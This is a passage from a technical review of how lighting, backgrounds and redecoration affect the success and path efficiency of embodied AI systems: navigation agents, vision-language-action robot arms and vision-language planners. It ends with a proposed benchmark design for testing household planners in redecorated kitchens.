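| Low | 63.9%, 0.638 | 71.3%, 0.707 | 78.5%, 0.784 |
| Normal | 62.5%, 0.625 | 77.1%, 0.765 | 80.5%, 0.804 |
| High | 59.6%, 0.596 | 71.9%, 0.716 | 84.8%, 0.845 |
| Very high | 61.3%, 0.613 | 75.0%, 0.746 | 81.4%, 0.814 |

SPL was almost equal to the success rate at every light level, so the average efficiency of successful routes never fell below 0.99. Very low light reduced success by 9 to 13 percentage points without making the successful routes noticeably less direct. The other light levels had smaller effects, in both directions. SigLIP2 did best in high light, but with 30 episodes for each of 12 targets, a 4-point gain could easily be chance.

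The target was in view from the start, so the robot again had little scope for detours. Subedi and colleagues ended each training episode after 15 seconds or at the first hard collision. If the lighting tests used the same limits, a robot that wandered too long would count as a failure. The training images may also have helped, because the researchers added four copies of each one with random changes that included colour and contrast.

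### Agents that know where the goal is

Longer routes are hard to find in these studies, but they do appear in an older one from 2021. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested agents in simulated flats and darkened the camera images. Some agents received the coordinates of their goal, so they always knew its distance and direction, while others received only the name of an object category. The researchers trained each kind with and without depth images, which makes the effect of depth easier to isolate than in VLN-PE.

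The table compares normal pictures with the strongest darkening, averaged over three runs. The last column is again SPL divided by success.

| Goal and camera | Success | SPL | Efficiency among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, colour only | 99.0% → 93.4% | 0.835 → 0.749 | 0.84 → 0.80 |
| Coordinates, colour and depth | 99.2% → 99.3% | 0.850 → 0.850 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Object, colour only | 31.8% → 11.7% | 0.145 → 0.049 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
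| Object, colour and depth | 35.4% → 23.3% | 0.176 → 0.106 | 0.50 → 0.46 |

The agent with coordinates and only a colour camera almost certainly took longer routes in the dark. It still succeeded 93.4% of the time, so the episodes it solved in normal light but failed in the dark can't have shifted the average much. Even if its normal-light routes in those episodes were perfectly direct, its other routes had an average efficiency of at least 0.83 in normal light, compared with 0.80 in the dark. As before, this assumes that the agent didn't solve new episodes in the dark. Depth images removed the effect for agents with coordinates but only reduced the loss of success for those looking for an object, perhaps because depth shows where the walls are but doesn't make a mug or an apple easy to recognise.

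Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a much larger effect in a map-building agent that won a 2020 contest in navigating to given coordinates. With only a colour camera, its success rate fell from 88.9% to 63.3% in low light and its SPL fell from 0.707 to 0.329, so its efficiency in successful episodes fell from 0.80 to 0.52. The loss of episodes that it no longer completed can't explain this drop either, because the episodes it still completed must have had an average efficiency of at least 0.71 before the light was lowered. The average episode, including failures, grew from 241 steps to 566. With depth images, it grew only from 185 to 208.

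Researchers still use this benchmark, but mostly to compare averages over all its kinds of image damage. In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose artificial neurons send brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Averaged over seven kinds of damage, including low light, it found its object in 13.7% of episodes, against 8.5% for a conventional agent. Its efficiency in successful episodes was 0.41, against 0.42 for the conventional agent, so it did better by succeeding more often rather than by taking more direct routes.

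Poor light lengthens some agents' routes and makes others fail more often, perhaps because only the first group knows the goal's coordinates. An agent that always knows the direction of its goal can take a wrong turn in the dark, notice that it is getting no closer and turn back. An agent that follows written directions has no such guide, and if it misses the doorway where it should turn left, the rest of the instructions may no longer make sense. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving the same agent both kinds of information. StereoNav, which Wang, Fang and colleagues developed, would suit such a test because it receives a written route and the target's exact or approximate location, which appears as a red dot in the camera picture when the target is in view. A tester could train one version with the location and one without, then compare their failures and path lengths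 in dim light.

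## Do robot arms run by vision-language-action models tolerate new lighting and backgrounds?

Most of the newest VLA models complete simulated tasks almost as often as usual when the lighting or background changes. Models from 2024 and 2025 were much less consistent, with some losing a few percentage points of their success rate and others losing nearly all of it. It's less clear whether the arms that still succeed take longer paths, because most tests only record whether the arm completed the task.

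### How much success did ten models lose?

*LIBERO-Plus* builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It tested ten VLA models and variants, which had learned the tasks in the original scenes, under seven kinds of change: lighting, background, object arrangement, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording and image sharpness. The background changes put new textures on the room or the surface under the objects, but not on the objects themselves.

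This table gives each model's success rate in the original scenes, then the percentage points it lost under four of the changes.

| Model | Original success | Lighting | Background | Camera position | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one copy for all tasks | 97.6% | 6.0 | 14.0 | 39.7 | 67.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 9.6 | 7.1 | 39.2 | 60.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 11.3 | 4.7 | 37.4 | 59.9 |
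| π0-fast | 85.5% | 12.5 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 60.7 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 14.6 | 15.7 | 78.4 | 87.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 27.1 | 2.8 | 78.5 | 51.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 36.1 | 15.2 | 90.9 | 44.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 49.7 | 64.6 | 78.8 | 48.9 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 56.9 | 37.4 | 83.9 | 46.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.1 | 51.2 | 75.4 | 72.4 |

The ten results are not all independent evidence, because half of the models are versions of OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA-OFT produces several movements at once, as continuous numbers instead of choices from a fixed list, and RIPT-VLA adds training by trial and error.

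A model that tolerated one of these changes didn't necessarily tolerate the other. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 2.8 points with new backgrounds, the smallest such loss, but 27.1 points with new lighting. The single OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all the tasks lost more with new backgrounds than with new lighting.

All ten models lost more performance when the camera moved than when either the lighting or the background changed, and eight also lost more when the arm started in a different pose. These comparisons depend on the size of each change. The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing far round the table, and a smaller move would presumably have done less harm. Moving the camera also changes which place on the table each part of the image shows, so the model has to match image to table again.

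Success rates differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the final version of the benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* reports that UniVLA completed 97% of tasks under new lighting in the group that varies where objects are, but only 26% in the group that varies which object to move. In the group that varies where objects are, π0-fast completed 98% of tasks with new backgrounds and 37% under new lighting.

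A separate experiment also tested OpenVLA-OFT with both cosmetic changes together, using 2,000 attempts per condition. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts with new backgrounds, 82% with new lighting and 67% with both. If the two changes had acted independently, it would have succeeded in at least 70%. Combining them may therefore reduce success slightly more than expected from their separate effects, although the benchmark's own significance test doesn't rule out chance (p = 0.12).

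In a small test with a real arm, new backgrounds hurt performance more, cutting success at picking up cookies from 66.7% to 26.7%. The percentages suggest about 15 attempts per condition, with successes falling from ten to four.

### How much does a wrist camera help?

Several models lost only about 10 points under new lighting, so *LIBERO-Plus* replaced camera images with black ones to test what the models relied on. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, but the three models tested still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the camera that views the whole scene was blacked out. The researchers concluded that the wrist camera makes these models stable under new lighting, because it gives a close view of shapes and points of contact.

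The blackout shows that the wrist view alone is often enough to finish a task, but new lighting can still change that view. A red lamp, for example, would redden close-ups too.

Comparing versions of the same model shows the wrist camera's effect more clearly. Under new lighting, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11.3 points with the wrist camera and 27.1 without it, a difference of about 16. The original OpenVLA, which also has no wrist camera, lost 72.1, so most of the gap between it and OpenVLA-OFT must come from something else, such as the different way of producing movements or the extra training.

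The benefit also depended on the task. In the final benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* gives these success rates under new lighting for two groups of tasks:

| OpenVLA-OFT | Long tasks with several steps | Tasks that vary the object to move |
|---|---|---|
| With a wrist camera | 89% | 74% |
| Without a wrist camera | 46% | 86% |

The wrist camera seems to have helped a great deal on long tasks, but the version without it did better at moving different objects. The two versions also came from different training runs, which may explain part of either difference.

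### Why doesn't tolerance of a new background prove understanding?

An arm can pass a background test without recognising the soup it is meant to pick up. If the soup was always in the same place during training, the arm may have learned only to reach for that place, and it will still do so when the wallpaper changes. Testers have to move the soup to detect this.

*LIBERO-Plus* compared the effects of adding objects and moving the target. For five models (π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA), added objects lowered success only marginally. Moving the target lowered it much more, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach. New backgrounds lowered WorldVLA's success by 64.6 points, so a model can tolerate added objects and still depend heavily on how the room looks.

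The researchers then tested whether the models used their instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on the tasks that vary the object to move, and fell substantially only on the long tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero across the models tested. In one example, the arm was told to put the butter in the basket but picked up the alphabet soup, the right object for that scene during training.

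These models probably recognise a familiar arrangement of objects and carry out the movement that went with it in training. Black images stop them, so they do need their cameras, but a black image is also unlike anything they saw in training and could disrupt even a model that used its images very little. A model that works this way can score well with new wallpaper and still fail when someone asks for a different object, such as the butter.

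Tolerance of new lighting can mislead in the same way. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shone simulated spotlights of random colour, height, strength and width on LIBERO scenes. In one group of tasks, the spotlights cut SmolVLA's success rate from 81.2% to 15.4%. A second copy of the model, trained on images with strongly altered colours, succeeded 79.4% of the time in normal light and 77.4% under the spotlights.

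The second copy looks far better until the task depends on colour. Watanabe and colleagues asked a real arm for either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In normal light, models trained with altered colours succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, against 78.8% for SmolVLA without that training. An arm that chose a ball at random and always finished the job would succeed 50% of the time. The training had apparently taught the models to ignore colour, so a test of lighting should include some tasks that require telling colours apart.

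### An earlier test in which OpenVLA did well

New lighting reduced OpenVLA's performance more than any other model's in *LIBERO-Plus*, but OpenVLA was the most tolerant of seven models in the earlier *VLATest*, which used random scenes created in 2024. For *VLATest*, Wang and colleagues took 1,434 runs in which a model had succeeded and repeated each scene three times, with the light between a twentieth and twenty times its usual strength. The models succeeded again in 61% of the repeats on average. OpenVLA succeeded in about 80%, while the two versions of Octo, a much smaller model, succeeded in less than 20%.

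The two studies used different tasks and differently trained copies of OpenVLA. *VLATest* varied only the strength of the lighting, while the later benchmark also changed its colour and direction. A good result in one lighting test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do in another.

Brighter light reduced success more than dimmer light. The models repeated about 40% of their successes when the light was more than eight times its usual strength, but 60% when it was 0.15 times its usual strength. Small changes to the camera's position and angle reduced success more overall, with the models repeating 34% of their successes.

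Nearly all of the effect of lighting came from one task, picking up an object. Excluding the two Octo models, the five remaining models repeated only 46% of their successes at this task, but 99% of their successes at moving one object near, onto or into another. It would be odd for such large changes in brightness to halve success at the simplest task and not affect three harder ones. The changes may have altered the images less in those three tasks, which is worth checking.

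Chance may also make the models look more sensitive to lighting than they were. Octo-small succeeded in only 54 of 4,000 scenes under the original lighting, so it might have failed many of those on a second try in the same light. Wang and colleagues don't report repeating the scenes with the lighting unchanged, which would have shown how often this happened.

Another early benchmark, *The Colosseum* (2024), tested five robot-arm models under 14 kinds of change. Success rates typically fell by 30 to 50% under a single change and by more than 75% under several at once. These figures cover changes to object size and physical properties as well as colour, texture and lighting.

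### Do newer models do better?

Researchers now often test new models on the final version of *LIBERO-Plus*, which makes recent results easier to compare. *CogACT2* (2026) reports scores for π0.5, Cosmos Policy and VLA-JEPA. Other results come from *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026), *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *JevVLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). The figures below are success rates in the changed scenes, not drops in success rate.

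| Model | Lighting | Background | Camera position | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 96.5% | 88.9% | 75.8% | 63.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.2% | 94.1% | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Baseline model in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* | 96.0% | 92.9% | 48.2% | 51.4% |
| VLA-JEPA | 95.6% | 93.6% | 63.3% | 67.1% |
| Model tested in *RoboSeed* | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
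| PLaW-VLA | 93.1% | 93.6% | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| JevVLA | 87.9% | 87.0% | 76.3% | 65.6% |
| Leap-VLA | 53.5% | 55.6% | 77.2% | 68.4% |

Six of the eight models succeeded more than 90% of the time under new lighting, and five of those six also did with new backgrounds. The model in *RoboSeed* succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, about 2 percentage points more than under new lighting and about 3 more than with new backgrounds. It attempted each changed scene only once, so the results don't show whether it would succeed again in the same scene.

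The best older models were already close to this level. On the same final benchmark, one version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.7% under new lighting and another scored 93.6% with new backgrounds. The main difference is that such scores are now common. Models have improved more on new starting poses, where the best of the ten older models scored only 46.2%.

All ten of the original models scored higher on lighting and background changes in the final version than in the first experiment, even though the final version left out easy scenes. This is perhaps because the designers also rebalanced the mix of changes.

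Unlike most newer models, Leap-VLA coped better with a moved camera than with new lighting or a new background. *Leap-VLA* suggests the model relies on shapes and motion but is too closely fitted to the brightness and colours of its training images. A buyer therefore can't assume a recent model will cope with new paint.

*Colosseum V2* compares π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model that learns only from demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks. Averaged over the benchmark's 11 visual changes, which include moving the camera, success fell as follows:

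| Model | One arm: success without changes | One arm: average drop | Two arms: success without changes | Two arms: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 29.2% | 28.6 points | 44.5% | 29.1 points |
| π0.5 | 21.2% | 7.7 points | 12.6% | 9.9 points |

(The drops leave out tasks in which a model originally succeeded less than 10% of the time, so they start from higher success rates than the ones shown.)

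Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 held up better because it has a larger image network (about 400 million parameters, against 11 million for ACT's) and had already been trained on pictures and text from the web. That's plausible, but the two models also differ in overall size and in how the researchers trained them for these tasks.

Comparing drops in percentage points also understates π0.5's relative loss, because it started from a lower success rate. When it controlled two arms, rewording the instruction lowered its success rate by 24.0 points, or 63.6% of the original rate, which implies an original rate of roughly 38% on the tasks counted. Its 9.9-point drop after visual changes would then be about a quarter of its original success rate.

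*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compares the same two models on a real arm inside a lit enclosure. When the testers switched off the enclosure's lamps and left only the room light, ACT's success rate at folding a towel fell from 60% to 7%. π0.5's success rate dropped less, but it also fell on all three tasks tested. The enclosure became quite dark, so missing visual information may explain part of the decline.

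### Do arms that succeed take worse paths?

In runs that failed under the random spotlights, Watanabe and colleagues found average deviations of 12 to 19 centimetres from the usual path of SmolVLA's hand. They didn't measure deviations in successful runs.

Valle and colleagues also studied movement in successful runs, testing five VLA models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots and four tasks. They repeated each of 1,864 runs that had passed the usual success check with five changes, which gave 9,320 changed runs. They then compared the hand's path in the original and changed runs by Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths lie.

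Three of the changes should leave the path much as it was:

- replacing the verb in the instruction with a synonym
- adding an object 10 centimetres from the target
- changing the brightness

The other two change the task, so the path should change as well:

- telling the robot not to do the task
- moving the target object

Of the five changes to the scene, only the change in brightness is cosmetic. An arm might sensibly move around an extra object, for example.

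At the medium threshold of 0.2 metres, 6,286 changed runs failed the success check, the path comparison or both. Of these, 1,776 failed only the success check, 1,991 failed only the path comparison, and 2,519 failed both. The path comparison flagged 40% of the 5,025 changed runs that passed the success check.

That 40% combines all five changes, so it is not the share of successful runs that brightness made worse. One of the five is the reversed instruction, where the comparison flags a path that stays too similar. Valle and colleagues describe the violation rates for brightness as moderate at this threshold. At the loosest threshold, the extra object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Brightness caused the most when OpenVLA had to put one object inside another.

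The way the researchers chose the thresholds also largely determines the overall rates. They set them from percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so the share of runs beyond each threshold was roughly known in advance:

| Threshold | Percentile of observed distances | Share expected to lie beyond it | Share of changed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | about the 20th | 80% | 77% |
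| 0.2 m | the 50th | 50% | 48% |
| 0.3 m | about the 80th | 20% | 25% |

The match isn't exact, partly because the two task-changing relations don't simply flag large distances. But if every distance had been half as large, thresholds chosen this way would also have halved, and the overall rates would have been about the same. The rates are more useful for comparing models or kinds of change at one threshold. Even then, a total over all models gives extra weight to EO-1, which supplied 39% of the original runs because it succeeded most often.

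The percentiles also don't show how much the paths vary when nothing changes. Valle and colleagues gave each pair of runs the same starting conditions, but they don't report repeating the original runs to see whether the models moved the same way. Some of the differences after a change in brightness may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

The best evidence about inefficient movement comes from two experts who watched videos of 192 flagged runs, half from the success check and half from the path comparison, and described what had gone wrong. Some runs that counted as successes had unnecessarily long paths, unstable grips or minor collisions. Several models made needless detours after the researchers added an irrelevant object.

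So arms take inefficient paths in some runs that count as successes. The study doesn't show how often new lighting causes this, because it doesn't report how many of the inefficient runs followed a change in brightness, and it compares the positions of the paths rather than their lengths.

A simulator can record the hand's position at every step, so testers could measure the effect on efficiency by calculating path lengths from the same runs they use to measure success.

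## Do vision-language planners plan differently when a room looks different?

A limited search of recent papers found no study that gives a vision-language planner the same household task in rooms that differ only in appearance and records how many actions it takes. Indirect evidence shows that VLMs misread some altered scenes and that planning systems sometimes fail as a result, but it doesn't show whether the plans that still succeed get longer.

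*VagueBench* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It places VLM-driven agents in AI2-THOR's kitchens, living rooms, bathrooms and bedrooms and studies how they cope with what it calls "ambient context illusions". It measures success, completed subgoals, faulty plans, empty plans and the share of actions that are invalid. That share partly reflects efficiency, because every invalid action wastes a step, but it misses steps wasted on valid actions, such as opening a cabinet the planner doesn't need. Wu, Tang and colleagues counted steps when they changed materials, lighting and decor, but their agents were navigating, not planning household tasks.

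### Do VLMs misread altered pictures?

A planner has to recognise objects such as a mug or a cabinet before it can plan with them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of recognition in 16 VLMs from five families using *RoboStressBench*, a set of 7,183 examples. Each question requires the model to point to an object or a free spot, describe where things are, judge an object's state or choose the right plan from a list.

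For part of the benchmark, the researchers made an altered copy of an ordinary picture and asked the same question about both. They made the edits with two image-editing models. Each instruction named one thing to change and listed what had to stay the same, such as the layout and camera position. One lighting edit put a patch of glare on the foreground surface, and one material edit covered a plain surface with a dense pattern. People then checked that the intended change was visible, the question still made sense and the recorded answer was right.

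| Model family | Ordinary picture | Altered picture | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.) Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 scored too low on the ordinary pictures to show much of a drop.

The three Qwen families clearly did worse on altered pictures, but redecorating a room might not have the same effect. The drops combine the effects of edits to material, lighting, viewpoint and geometry, so some come from added clutter or an object that blocks the view. The edits were also meant to make the answer harder to see. If glare hides a cabinet handle, a VLM will miss the handle even if it has never relied on a spurious cue (a visual feature that accompanied the right action in training but that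 the task doesn't require).

The scoring is also stricter than a planner needs. When a question asks for a box around an object, the model's box counts as correct in the main score only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 95% of the total area the two cover. GPT-5.5 met that threshold 15% of the time. At a 50% threshold, it succeeded 80% of the time, so it usually found roughly the right place, which would often be enough for a planner that only has to name the target object.

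Wu, Zhao and colleagues also give a table of all 16 models' scores on each kind of difficult picture. Qwen3.5-35B had the best overall score.

| What makes the picture difficult | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material:** dark surface | 53.5% | 48.8% | 66.5% |
| Object blends into background | 58.3% | 51.8% | 69.0% |
| Busy pattern | 58.8% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Transparent object | 39.1% | 45.7% | 60.7% |
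| Reflections | 31.1% | 31.1% | 45.3% |
| **Lighting:** whole picture too bright | 54.4% | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| Part of picture too bright | 65.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% |
| Whole picture too dark | 41.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% |
| Part of picture too dark | 53.4% | 46.6% | 59.2% |

Averaged over the pictures, GPT-5.5 scored about 49% for material and 54% for lighting, and Gemini-3.1 scored about 47% and 48%. There are no scores for these two models on the same pictures without the difficulty, so we can't tell how much accuracy they lost. The reflection and glare pictures also came with different questions, so GPT-5.5's low score on reflections doesn't prove that reflections are worse for it than glare. Every answer had a limit of 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room for reasoning.

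On the 821 planning questions, GPT-5.5 scored 57% and Gemini-3.1 scored 56%. One version of Qwen3VL scored 99.8%, while a smaller version scored 64%. This large gap within one family is a reason for caution about what the questions measure. A still picture also gives the model only one chance to read the scene. A planner in a real kitchen could look again from another angle, so a misreading might add a few actions rather than make the task fail.

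### Does a misreading change the plan?

A small drop in recognition accuracy can lead to a much larger drop in planning performance. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning system built around SimVLM, a small VLM trained on six grid-world games, including one in which a player has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. SimVLM looks at a picture of the board, describes it and predicts what a list of moves would do. GPT-4o turns the rules and the description into a formal planning problem, checking its work against SimVLM's predictions, and conventional planning software then looks for a solution.

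The researchers tested the system on boards drawn in styles that SimVLM had seen in training and in styles that it hadn't.

| Measure, averaged over six games | Familiar style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| SimVLM describes the board correctly | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| SimVLM predicts the result of the moves | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| SimVLM judges whether the moves reach the goal | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Average of all SimVLM's outputs | 87.3% | 86.0% |
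| The whole system finds a correct plan | 70.0% | 54.1% |

SimVLM's average barely changed, but its descriptions got noticeably worse. Hao and colleagues explain that a misread object often doesn't affect a given list of moves because the moves never involve it. A planner has less room for error because a wrongly placed wall or box anywhere near the route can spoil the plan. This probably explains much of the 16-point fall in planning success. Success fell in five of the six games, most sharply in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, where it went from 55.8% to 25.1%.

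The two sets of boards were separate random samples, not the same boards in two styles, so layout difficulty may explain some of the difference. SimVLM's better predictions in the new styles suggest that the samples did differ. When the colours and arrangements were new, the system also lost between 6 and 7 points on each of two 3D tasks, one with several robots and one about assembling blocks.

Hao and colleagues report whether plans succeed but not how long they are, and their system could well become less efficient without failing. If SimVLM mistakes a patch of safe ice for a hole, the planning software will send the player around it, and the longer plan will still succeed.

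In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) studied planners that also had to explore. They had eleven VLMs control a simulated robot in 16 homes, offices, clinics and schools. In each episode, an evacuation alarm has gone off, and the robot must check every room, map the objects and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The VLM can turn the robot, send it to an object or through a doorway it can see, or end the episode. It gets ten actions per room.

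The study measures exploration by the share of rooms entered, objects seen and action budget used, and by how often the robot stops early with rooms unvisited and how often a movement command fails. In normal conditions, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both used 62% of their budget on average, but Gemini entered 98% of the rooms and Claude 74%. Qwen3-VL 235B used 37% because it nearly always stopped early, after entering about half the rooms. An agent that already knows the building typically needs about 52% of the budget to enter every room and look in all four directions, so Gemini seems to have explored fairly directly.

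The researchers then repeated some episodes in darkness, in smoke or with errors in the robot's movements. A program stored each VLM's map, so forgetting couldn't affect the results. The table gives the change in percentage points, first for the eight open-weight models and then for the three commercial ones.

| Condition | Objects seen | Seen objects that the VLM put on its map correctly |
|---|---|---|
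| Normal (score, not change) | 39%, 65% | 55%, 77% |
| Dark, about 4 lux | −2, −4 | −8, −9 |
| Very dark, about 1 lux | −7, −12 | −28, −31 |
| Smoke, 10 m visibility | 0, −1 | −5, −4 |
| Smoke, 5 m visibility | −8, −14 | −8, −6 |
| Smoke, 2.5 m visibility | −25, −39 | −16, −14 |
| Strong movement errors | +4, +1 | −2, −1 |

In the very dark buildings, the robot's camera still captured most of the objects, but the VLMs left many of them off the map or recorded them wrongly. A household planner that failed to record a mug might have to search for it again later. Dense smoke mostly stopped the robot from seeing objects at all. Only 30 of 117 large objects remained visible through the smoke in a set of fixed test views.

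These conditions are much harsher than a redecoration. A normal office has about 400 lux, and 1 lux is the minimum for emergency escape routes. La Malfa and colleagues report what share of the budget the robots used in normal conditions, but they don't report it for the harsher ones, so their results don't show whether the robots took more actions in the dark.

The VLMs showed no significant change in how well they chose among the rooms they had entered. Proving that the choices were unaffected would take an equivalence test. In dense smoke, for instance, the quality of the choices fell by an average of 9 or 10 points compared with random choice, but the fall varied widely between models.

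A room's name can influence a planner more than the room's contents. La Malfa and colleagues took finished episodes and had each VLM repeat its final choice after they swapped the name of its chosen room with that of another, for example "living room" with "bedroom". The objects and doorways stayed the same. The commercial models switched to the other room in 22% of cases, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Open-weight models switched in 33% and 9% of cases, respectively. Gemini 4 Argon showed no effect. Redecoration could change plans in the same way if, say, steel cabinets led a planner to call a kitchen a laboratory, but the study didn't test that.

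### Can a planner succeed just as often but take longer?

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested OpenAI's o1 model as the planner for a real robot arm. The robot had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the planner can't see. The model chose which part to move next and had 20 moves to open the box. Depending on the trial, it received colour images, colour and depth images, or an exact written description of each part's position.

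It opened the box in 8 of 10 trials with each kind of input. All eight successes came within 11 moves with colour images and within 15 with the exact description. A simple strategy modelled on human behaviour reached the same success rate within nine moves.

The difference between 11 and 15 moves is weak evidence, because it depends on when the eighth successful trial happened to finish. It also comes from changing the type of information, not how the box looked. Surprisingly, the written description didn't help, even though the model misjudged the result of only 5% of its moves with it, compared with about 22% with colour images.

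Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping the model escape loops of repeated moves. They tested this by giving GPT-4o false reports about the results of its moves in a simulated lockbox. With accurate reports, it succeeded in 23% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded almost three times as often and got into fewer loops. With even more false reports, it did worse. This supports their explanation, although the simulation used a different model and both models are now old.

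A planner might therefore take fewer actions in a redecorated room because it perceives the room less accurately and happens to break out of a loop of repeated actions. Testers who find a shorter plan should read its actions before concluding that the new decor made the room easier to understand.

### When should a change in looks change the plan?

Some changes that affect little more than an object's surface, such as dirt, should still change the plan. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) gives VLMs instructions such as "Consume coffee from a mug, then wash and store the mug". The robot can take a clean mug straight to the coffee machine, but it has to wash a dirty one first, and if the sink is full, it has to clear the sink before washing the mug.

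The benchmark has 108 such tasks in AI2-THOR, and the software handles all movement. At each turn, the VLM receives the current and previous views and writes a complete plan, but the robot carries out only the first action before the VLM plans again. Images more than doubled the success rate for all but the weakest models. Yang and colleagues found that images made little difference to high-level planning in their tests, so the benefit of images depends on whether the task requires looking.

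Lighting could affect a plan by causing the model to misread the scene. In one failed run, GPT-4o mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that a pan was already on a lit burner. Shadows and clutter caused similar mistakes. Tupini and colleagues found these cases by browsing failed runs, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

*AsgardBench* would need one adjustment to measure efficiency, because it counts very long detours as failures. It limits each run to 20 steps or twice the number of steps in a known solution, whichever is greater.

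### A direct test for planners

The following design tests whether redecoration changes a planner's action count. The task is "Put a clean mug in the cabinet", and the only mug is on the counter. If the mug is clean, the best plan has six actions: find the mug, pick it up, find the cabinet, open it, put the mug inside and close the cabinet. If the mug is dirty, the best plan has eleven, assuming that running water cleans the mug, because the robot must also find the sink, put the mug in it, turn the tap on, turn it off and pick the mug up again. A planning program given a complete description of the kitchen should confirm both counts.

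The tester uses 30 kitchens and runs the planner five times in each of these versions:

- the original kitchen, in two separate sets of five runs
- the original kitchen with lamps that are 1% brighter
- new materials on the walls, floor and cabinet fronts
- new lamps with a different colour and a moderately different brightness
- new ornaments on shelves that the task doesn't involve
- all three kinds of redecoration together
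- the original kitchen with a dirty mug
- the fully redecorated kitchen with a dirty mug

That makes 1,350 runs. Each of the five runs with new materials should use a different set, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. The furniture stays the same because Srivastava and colleagues found that swapping objects changed path lengths.

Three things need to stay the same in every version of the room. The software that carries out "find the mug" should get the mug's position from the simulator, because new paint might confuse camera software instead of the planner. The picture should make clear what the robot is holding. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand around held objects, and every model they tested did worse without it, in one case because the model mistook a held mug for one standing on the table. A new worktop could cause the same mistake. A person should also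 be able to tell a clean mug from a dirty one, because if new lamps hide the dirt, washing the mug to be safe is reasonable.

The tester records success, every action including failed ones, the number of planner calls, and the VLM's first plan. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) already reports action counts and planner calls for simulated household tasks, so collecting these measures is practical. The first plan helps locate a problem. If it has six actions in both kitchens but the robot takes eleven in the redecorated one, the planner changed the plan during the task. A limit of 60 actions would allow the tester to observe long detours.

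Repeated runs are necessary even when the VLM's randomness setting is zero. La Malfa and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol twice from the same starting points at that setting, and the share of rooms it entered differed between the two runs by an average of 14 percentage points.

Half an action per run is a sensible margin for the equivalence test. Washing a clean mug takes five needless actions, so this margin equals one needless wash in every ten runs. Suppose redecoration has no effect, and the planner washes 10% of clean mugs in any kitchen but otherwise follows the best plan. Then 150 pairs of runs would have a 79% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. For success rate, 150 pairs would support a margin of about 8 percentage points if only 10% of pairs have different outcomes by chance.

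The table shows how to interpret some possible results. The action counts cover clean-mug tasks that the planner completed in both kitchens, and the brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Result after redecoration | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Success stays within its margin, the planner takes 0.1 more actions (−0.2 to 0.4), and it still washes dirty mugs | Plan efficiency is invariant within half an action for this task and these changes |
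| Success stays within its margin, but the planner takes 1.0 more actions (0.6 to 1.4), with no such difference between the two original sets or with the 1% brighter lamps | Redecoration makes successful plans longer |
| Success falls, but the action count stays within its margin | Redecoration causes failures, not longer plans |
| The planner takes 1.0 more actions, and the 1% brighter lamps have the same effect | The planner is sensitive to tiny changes in the image, whether or not they look like redecoration |
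| The action count stays the same, but the planner puts dirty mugs away unwashed in both kitchens | The planner may not be using its images, so its steady plans are not evidence of invariance |
| The planner takes 0.3 more actions (−0.3 to 0.9) | The test is inconclusive |

The tester should also compare the lists of actions kitchen by kitchen, in case opposite changes cancel out in the average. In the dirty-mug versions, a lower action count can reflect a mistake, because a planner that overlooks the dirt uses five fewer actions and leaves a dirty mug in the cabinet.

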